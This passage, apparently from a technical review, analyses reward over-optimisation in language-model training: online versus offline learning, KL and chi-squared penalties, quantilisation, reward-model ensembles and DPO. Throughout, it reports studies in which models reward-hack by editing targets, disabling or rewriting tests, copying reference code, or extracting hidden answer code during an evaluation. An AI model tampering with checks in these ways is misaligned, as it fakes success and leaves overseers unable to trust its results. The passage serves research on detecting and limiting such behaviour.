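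Both points seem right, and the loop does harm without the policy intending any. But the objection changes which flaws a developer should worry about. A policy that learns from its own samples will probably pick up the flaw that already earns it reward most often, rather than the rater's worst flaw, which an adversary would look for.

Lyu and colleagues define a flaw's exposure as the product of the number of outputs per step, the probability that the starting policy produces the flaw, and the probability that the judge accepts it. They fine-tuned the policy on all 14 families of flaws at once, with each family making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and changed these shares between runs. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the flaw that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs.

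The adversarial picture fits better later in a run. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two flaws, one that the judge accepted more often and one that the policy produced more often. The more common flaw spread first in all four runs, but by step 300 the one the judge accepted more often had replaced it in three. Once nearly every output in a group contains the same flaw, having it no longer raises an output's score above the group's average, so only something with a higher acceptance rate can gain. A policy can therefore move from a common flaw to one the judge accepts more often without any planning.

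An online rater only has to be accurate on the outputs the policy is likely to produce during the run, which depend a great deal on the starting policy. A flaw that appears once in 100 million outputs has about a 0.5% chance of turning up in a run of 512,000, unless training on other outputs makes it more common.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file for the solution and another that tests it, and it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

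Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats that had passed the tests. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but within 100 steps several were exploiting the tests, and two reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters stayed near zero.

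Each model also cheated mainly in one way. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target number to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the examples almost always disabled the test. Both methods would have earned the same reward, so the reward would not have led a learner that searched all possible outputs to stick to one.

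Ordinary learning can also make a flaw in the reward easier for the policy to find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on deliberately biased graders, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias. It began sooner when the feature the grader favored tended to accompany real success early in training. This is plausibly because the updates that made good answers more common also made the feature more common, before the policy had separately learned to exploit it.

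The difficulty of the problems matters for a similar reason. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, models exploited the flaws in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted flaws with hard problems, and in none of the runs on easy problems. On a hard problem, the flawed output may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, which gives it a large advantage. *Kevin* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model trained to write fast code for graphics processors. An early 7-billion-parameter version often copied the reference program it was meant to improve, because it rarely wrote a correct program of its own. Switching to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model helped, but the developers still had to add stricter checks. These cases fit Dearnaley's qualification that a flaw must be easier to exploit than the task is to do.

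When exploitation will start is harder to predict than which flaw will spread first. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs cheated. Policies that cheated more at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Onset came earlier with more outputs per prompt. These findings are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result, because Lyu and colleagues compared flaws within a run under nearly constant settings, while Deng and colleagues also varied model size, prompt order and learning rate.

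Dearnaley qualifies his argument about offline training in a footnote. A policy trained offline didn't write the outputs in its dataset, so it will produce different ones once people use it. The shift away from familiar outputs still happens, but later than in online training, when there may be no further training. Accurate ratings across the dataset therefore protect the training process better than they protect the finished policy.

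The fine-tuning experiment by Khalifa and colleagues gives some support to his ranking. After training on a fixed dataset with 1.2% cheats, the models almost never cheated, and the online stage then made cheating common. But the fixed stage was plain imitation, with no reward to maximise, so it isn't a fair stand-in for an offline method such as DPO. Most of these models also first learned to cheat from the fixed dataset.

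### Feedback that returns the truth

In ordinary reinforcement learning, online interaction protects against overestimates. Suppose a program learning Go overrates a risky opening. It plays the opening, loses more often than predicted, and lowers its estimate. A program that learns from a fixed set of recorded games may never get this correction, because the opening may not appear in the records. By this reasoning, Dearnaley's ranking looks backwards.

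The difference is that a game of Go returns its actual result, while a frozen reward model returns the same score for the same text, however often the policy produces it. In the example of the rare flaw, the frozen reward model gives top scores to all 51 flawed outputs. An accurate judge would give them low scores, and the flaw would become rarer from the start.

Online training corrects a policy's errors about which outputs score well, because the policy tries its own outputs and gets their actual scores. It doesn't correct the reward model's errors about which outputs are good, and it gives the policy more chances to benefit from them. The correction of the policy's errors may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found that online training often reaches higher quality than offline training. If the reward model is accurate enough over the range that a run covers, this correction could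 improve quality more than the extra exposure to the reward model's errors reduces it.

Some graders give scores close to the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues note that in maths problems with known answers, matching the answer is nearly the same as solving the problem. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with such rule-based checks, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them easy to exploit in large training runs and expensive to retrain. Dearnaley allows that a proof checker might have no flaws to exploit.

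A fallible model can grade an output wrongly even when it has the correct answer to compare against. Lyu and colleagues' judges received the correct answer with each output, and some still accepted the brace. An exact check can also fail if the policy can change it, as it could in the puzzle with the editable test file.

### Evidence from large training runs

The clearest example with a learned reward is the final stage of R1's training. DeepSeek had fitted a reward model for helpfulness to 66,000 pairs of answers, compared by its DeepSeek-V3 model rather than by people. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because they found that longer training with them could lead to exploitation of the rewards. In a supplementary experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming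 contests, fell.

This looks like over-optimisation in a serious training run, and DeepSeek-AI interprets it that way. But the reward model was trained on questions that didn't involve reasoning, and programming contests test a different skill from the one it scored. Some of the decline may simply be the model getting worse at a task the helpfulness reward didn't cover. There was no offline run for comparison.

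OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small verbal habit that grew much as the loop predicts. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Staff traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for that personality tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. As training continued, the words also became more common in outputs without the Nerdy prompt.

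Here a reward with a slight, unnoticed bias made the rare word "goblin" common. OpenAI also reused some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning data, so online training was probably not the only cause. OpenAI does not state whether the reward came from a learned model. Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless, so the case shows a proxy's bias spreading but not a fall in overall quality.

Much of the other evidence from large systems involves tests and checking programs rather than learned reward models. Khalifa and colleagues built their puzzle to resemble the test tampering that MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, had documented in production training in 2025. Signs of exploitation can also appear after training. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task,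 measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

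The result shows how much a score can depend on whether the grader catches exploitation, but it doesn't show that online training caused the cheating, because METR tested a finished model and had no offline-trained version to compare it with. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both models come from the same base, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek also skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero, so the amount of online training may not fully explain the gap, and *EvalSafetyGap* calls the evidence only suggestive.

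## Limits placed on an online run

Developers limit an online run mainly by restricting how far the policy can move from the reference policy, or by changing the reward to make its flaws harder to exploit. If either method worked well enough, online training would no longer have the extra exposure to Goodhart's law that Dearnaley describes.

### Where a KL penalty lets the policy settle

With a KL penalty, training maximises

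average of r(y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π,

where r(y) is the reward for output y. To derive the optimal policy used in Gans's example, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/λ) over the reference policy's outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

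λ ln Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

Suppose again that one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs is of a useless type. Every other output gets the same reward, and the useless type gets that reward plus a bonus. Compared with the reference policy, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has exp(bonus/λ) times the odds of producing a useless output.

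| Penalty λ | Share of flawed outputs, bonus of 1 | KL divergence, bonus of 1 (nats) | Share of flawed outputs, bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 69% |
| 0.15 | 7% | 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 9.2 | over 99.9% |

With a bonus of 1, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the flaw's share of outputs from 1.5% to 69%. A developer who found the model acceptable at 0.2 and relaxed the penalty to let it learn more would have had little warning. The flaw reaches half of all outputs when λ is about bonus / ln(1/p), where p is the flaw's probability under the reference model. Here that value is 0.109. To choose a safe λ, the developer needs to know the largest bonus that the reward model gives by mistake, and if she knew that, she could probably fix the mistake.

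The same formula shows how much less accurate the rater can be when the penalty is applied. An error on outputs with reference probability p does limited damage as long as it stays well below λ ln(1/p). At λ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.92 points for outputs that occur once in 10,000 and 1.38 points for those that occur once in a million. Each tenfold drop in frequency allows only another 0.23 points of error. A penalty strong enough to suppress a flawed output also suppresses an excellent answer that is equally rare under the reference policy and has the same reward.

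Developers often adjust λ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which fails more gradually. A limit of one nat keeps the flaw to about 16% of outputs, however large its bonus. But the limit restricts only how often an output appears, not how high it scores, and a few enormous scores can dominate an average.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. A power law is heavy-tailed and a normal distribution is light-tailed.

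If the chance that the proxy's error exceeds x is 1/x³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs and average 1,500. A policy could copy the reference policy almost exactly but give such outputs 1% of the time. Its average proxy score would rise by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gave outputs with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the score would rise by the same amount and the divergence would fall to 0.0024 nats. Using still rarer and larger errors, a policy can achieve any gain in average proxy score at an arbitrarily small divergence. If the errors are normally distributed with variance 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.55.

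True value barely changes in the process if it is light-tailed, because a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy must then have nearly the same average true value, whether or not value and error are independent. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", where the proxy score grows without limit but the answers are no better than without optimisation. In the formula for the penalised optimum, Z becomes infinite, so for every policy there is another that scores higher.

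Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value have the opposite effect. If value and error are independent standard normal variables, multiplying probabilities by exp(reward/λ) raises the average of each by 1/λ. As with best-of-n, half of the proxy gain is a gain in true value, and halving λ doubles that gain. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that true value grows without limit as λ approaches zero if value and error are both light-tailed and value has no upper limit.

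They then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama sequences are the better guide because no developer starts from a policy that writes random tokens.

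Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so a separate search looked for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own outputs, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a large gain in reward from a small divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

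Kwa and colleagues don't think that the catastrophic outcome is inevitable, even with heavy tails. The low-KL policies are only one of many families of high-scoring policies, and which one the learner reaches depends on the training dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case true value could grow as well. They are more worried about runs that cap the divergence or steer it towards a target, because the easiest way to raise the reward further in such a run is to make rare exploits more extreme.

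An online learner also has to find the extreme outputs before it can learn from them. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that presents the same argument, a reader objects that these outputs would have to appear during training, where their huge scores would be easy to spot. The respondent accepts the criticism for current methods but says future ones might be better optimisers and harder to observe. The objection seems right for ordinary runs, which would probably never sample a one-in-a-billion output.

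If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed noise can't explain the drops in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's error depends on true quality. They describe a proxy that is correct on average at every level of true quality, but noisy for middling answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then nearly all middling, because only middling answers can be badly overrated.

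Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case but not the ordinary one, since the flaw in the table had a bonus of only 1 and still came to dominate. It can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

### Limiting how much more common any output can become

Quantilisation caps the probability of each output directly. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can then be more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution. If each action does a hidden amount of harm that is never negative,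 the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound loosens as q shrinks, from 10 times at q = 0.1 to 100 times at q = 0.01.

With q = 0.01, the flaw that occurs once in 10,000 outputs can make up at most 1% of the quantiliser's outputs, even if its bonus is a million points. Best-of-100 has the same limit, because an output can't be selected unless it is among the hundred drawn. An online policy has no such limit, because each update starts from the distribution that the previous update produced.

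Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines true performance as the explicit reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k in the base distribution, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its explicit reward minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee. The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be hugely positive, because disastrous and wonderful actions can then cancel out in the base distribution's average, and the quantiliser might keep only the disastrous ones.

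MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit also weakens as texts get longer if a policy quantilises each token separately. With q = 0.1, such a policy could make some ten-token phrase 10 billion times as common as under the base policy. To keep the limit useful, the developer has to rank whole answers.

Carey tested quantilisers in three small game environments with exploitable proxy rewards. In all three, the quantilisers did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. But only one quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations, by copying the top 1% of them in a hopping task. In the other two games, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. All the quantilisers learned from fixed demonstrations, so these results show little about limiting an online loop.

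### A penalty that grows faster for rare outputs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the penalty but replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1, with y drawn from π.

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Increasing a flaw's frequency from one in 10,000 outputs to one in ten makes it 1,000 times as common, which adds 0.6 nats of KL but about 100 units of chi-squared divergence.

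The choice comes from their definition of a proxy, which is a reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the policy worse than the reference policy by the true reward. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

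A developer can maximise the right-hand side without access to the true reward, and if it is above zero, true quality has improved. In practice, she multiplies √χ² by the proxy's standard deviation and by √(1 − ρ²), then subtracts the result from the average proxy reward. This penalty can be weaker when the proxy and true rewards are more closely correlated.

In Gans's three-answer example, ρ is 0.88 and the recommended coefficient is about 0.034. With this coefficient, the optimal policy gives the good answer A about 95% of the time and the overrated answer C about 5%. True acceptance is 0.875, compared with 0.743 before training and about 0.862 under the best possible KL penalty. The theorem guarantees at least 0.834.

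A mistake in the coefficient also does less harm with the chi-squared penalty than with the KL penalty. If the developer makes the chi-squared penalty ten times too weak, acceptance falls to 0.78. If she makes the KL penalty ten times too weak, at 0.0035 instead of 0.035, acceptance falls to 0.44 and C makes up 93% of answers.

She can estimate the correlation from human judgements of the reference policy's outputs, which she can't do for the largest mistaken bonus. But that sample may miss a rare flaw in the proxy. If it does, and the proxy is otherwise perfect, she would estimate a correlation of 1 and apply no penalty.

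Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a language-model experiment with a gold reward. Training without a penalty lowered the score from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median score over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Most of the benefit therefore came from having either penalty, and chi-squared's 0.13 advantage is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. The chi-squared runs were more consistent and worked across a wider range of coefficients.

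Their other change matters for systems that take many actions in a row. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. In one simulated task, a policy gave insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy by the usual measure, but its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

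Laidlaw and colleagues penalised changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the insulin task, the reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands). Training with a KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, which did not improve on the reference policy. A KL penalty on the occupancy measure gave −48.9, and a chi-squared penalty gave −47.6. Penalising individual actions is equivalent to penalising the occupancy measure for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, but not for agents that use tools over many steps.

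### Stopping before the proxy and the goal diverge

DeepSeek relied on experience to decide how long to train R1 on preference-based rewards. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a stopping rule from geometry instead.

A policy's occupancy measure can be treated as a point in space. The average reward is then a linear function of the point's position, and each reward function has a direction in which its average increases fastest. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises both rewards. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

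Suppose the angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's is at most θ, and the policy is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The angle between the policy's movement and the true direction could then be as large as φ + θ. The true reward is certain to rise only if this sum is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. The developer can measure cos φ, because it is the proxy's current rate of increase per unit of distance, as a fraction of its maximum rate. She should stop when this fraction falls below sin θ, which is 50% if θ is 30° and about 87% if θ is 60°.

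Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule often stopped training too early, which lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. If the true angle is larger than the developer assumed, the rule may give no protection.

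That angle could be hard to use for language models because it counts all possible outputs equally, however rare they are. In Gans's example, the overrated answer makes up only 2% of the reference policy's outputs but counts as much as each of the other two, so the angle is exactly 90° even though the correlation on those outputs is 0.88. Nearly all possible texts are gibberish that no policy will produce, and they would dominate the angle.

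### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble of reward models changes the reward rather than the distance. If one model overrates an output and the others don't, their disagreement is a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human graders.

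"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the lowest score and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when labels were noisy. The plain average still over-optimised with noisy labels, because one model that badly overrates a response can raise the average.

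Online training was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalising its variance both reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The ensemble therefore allowed a penalty 20 times weaker, which leaves the policy more room to improve.

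Taking the lowest score from several reward models, or penalizing variance among their scores, depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a particular flaw. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five overrate it is one in 100,000. If the error comes from something they share, such as graders who liked an authoritative tone, that probability is still 10%. When the shared error occurs, even the lowest of the five scores is too high, and the variance is close to zero.

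Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined this using human comparisons rather than a gold model's. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to score the same outputs too highly, and using larger models didn't remove this effect.

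Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Neither kind eliminated exploitation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. All the ensemble members shared these biases. Ensembles have therefore reduced over-optimisation with human preference data, but the claim that they practically eliminate it has not held up.

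### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Pretraining five reward models takes a lot of compute, and researchers have since looked for ways to get varied models with less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of one network and have separate scoring layers, and others that average the parameters of several models. Both reduce the compute needed, but reward models that share a network are more likely to make the same errors.

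Other researchers have looked for penalties that restrict the policy less than KL does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes per-token KL penalties as still widely used, but proposes penalising changes in the reward model's internal representation of the outputs instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes gradient regularisation, but warns that its theory covers only certain kinds of exploitation, so developers should monitor for others separately.

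Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping has held up better. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the model could cheat by writing its own version of the test function. Without a penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of responses when the system prompt matched the training prompt. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but largely by preventing the model from learning. The model's accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

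The reward here came from a test program rather than a learned reward model, and the program gave successful cheats the same reward as correct solutions. The formula for the penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of outputs with equal reward by the same factor, so no choice of λ could have made correct solutions more likely relative to the cheats.

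## How training on a fixed dataset over-optimises

Offline training can over-optimise even when every rating in the dataset is correct, because the finished policy may favour outputs that the dataset doesn't contain. Researchers studied this problem in simulated robots and video games before DPO existed. Dearnaley's argument that the offline learner can exploit only errors in the ratings doesn't account for it.

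### Overrated actions that no trial corrects

Many reinforcement learning programs learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Q-learning, a common method, moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The dataset may contain no example of a′ in that situation, in which case the target depends on a guess.

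Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error and give three causes. The dataset may lack the action, it may have too few examples to show what the action usually leads to, or the network may fit common actions at the expense of rare ones.

These errors can go in either direction, but choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. Suppose five actions are missing from the data, each has a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the five estimates averages about 1.16. The targets for earlier situations include this overestimate. If every step adds another 1.16 and γ is 0.99, the total overestimate approaches 116.

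In online training, trying the overrated action would correct the estimate, as in the Go example. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help online by encouraging exploration. Offline training collects no new data, so it can't correct overestimates this way.

In one experiment, offline learners were trained to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using only data that another program had collected. The first dataset held the experience of a program that had trained for a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions. The second held a million steps from an expert program. The third grew as two programs learned from it at the same time, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it. In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the program that had collected the data. The learner with expert data soon began to take actions that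 the expert wouldn't have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the two programs, which had exactly the same data. Only the program that acted could test its own overestimates.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment with a simulated running robot. The true return rose early in training and then fell sharply. More data generally didn't prevent the fall, which suggests it wasn't ordinary overfitting. The curve resembles the one Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, except that the proxy here is the value estimate. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a related failure on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy whose data they were trained on.

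Even perfect labels don't solve the problem. Suppose a program learns from a record of correct actions and errs at a rate ε in situations like those in the record. Over H steps, the best possible guarantee on its total mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If the program can also get correct labels for the situations it reaches itself, the guarantee grows only with Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

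Offline learning sometimes works. Levine and colleagues mention a robot that learned to grasp objects well from about 500,000 recorded attempts, although further online training improved it considerably. They also note that standard methods can do very well on data from a policy that acts at random, because such data cover every action.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

DPO would seem to avoid extrapolation error, since it has no separate value function and never searches for the highest-scoring output. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives the reward of an output y as

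r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z.

Z is expensive to estimate, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. If w is the preferred output and l the rejected one, the difference is

m = λ × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))].

The predicted probability that a grader prefers w is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the DPO loss is minus its logarithm:

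loss = ln(1 + exp(−m)).

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of the model's score. That quantity is therefore called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because under mild assumptions every set of Bradley–Terry preferences has a policy that represents it.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" (2023) left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO, but suggested that a slight late decline in one dialogue run might be an example.

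### An output that the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends on the preferred and rejected outputs only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and the dataset contains one correct judgement, that A is better than B. Output C is useless and doesn't appear in the data. The table compares two trained policies at λ = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
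|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998999 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 2.29 |
| Policy 2 | 0.998 | 0.000998 | 0.001002 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Policies 1 and 2 have identical losses, even though policy 1 gives the useless output, C, 99.9% of the time and policy 2 gives the best output 99.8% of the time. Under policy 1, the implicit reward is 0.23 for C, −0.61 for A and −1.30 for B. Nothing in the data contradicts this ranking.

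A KL penalty computed on the policy's own outputs would favour policy 2, whose divergence is about a third as large. The DPO loss is derived from a KL-penalised objective, but DPO training never computes the divergence. A separately trained reward model could also overrate C, but the policy would have to sample C to gain reward from the error, and the KL penalty would grow as C became more common. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so overrating an output means producing it more often.

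In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies reach the lowest loss, and some of them favour outputs outside the data. This happens because each comparison constrains only the difference between two log-probabilities, and a dataset has far fewer comparisons than there are possible outputs. In their simplest example, one grader prefers the first of two outputs and another prefers the second. The loss is lowest whenever the two are equally probable, whether each has half of the probability or almost all of it goes to a third output that is not in the data.

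The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. If a policy stored a separate adjustable score for every output, training from the reference policy would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. A would become more likely and C less likely. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so an update that makes B less likely can make A less likely too.

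To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network to make a short sequence of choices, each among three options. They first trained it on three example sequences and then on a single comparison, an extreme case chosen to exaggerate the effect. DPO and two related methods, at three values of λ, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few of them. The DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs.

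### Preferences that are nearly certain

A different weakness of DPO concerns the outputs that are in the dataset. Suppose graders prefer A to B with probability p. The loss is lowest when m = ln(p/(1 − p)), which means that training multiplies the policy's odds of A against B by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/λ).

If p is 75%, the odds grow threefold at λ = 1 and ninefold at λ = 0.5, so λ controls how far the policy moves. If p is 99.9%, they grow about a thousandfold and a millionfold at those same values. If p is 100%, the optimal odds are infinite at every λ, and the KL term no longer sets a limit. Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023. As *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) summarises it, DPO overfits the dataset when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, because it ignores the KL term.

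Preference labels often look more certain than they are. If a dataset gives each pair only one label, a pair on which graders would split 60 to 40 looks the same as one on which they would all agree. In both cases, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin m grows. A reward model fitted to the same labels has this problem too, but its scores are still finite when the developer stops fitting it, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy can move from the reference model to raise them.

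Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation) as a remedy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes its objective as the probability that graders prefer the policy's output to a competing one, minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so even a certain preference offers only a finite gain. A third method, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), uses another loss on the same margin. In the forms that Rafailov and colleagues tested, the three losses are:

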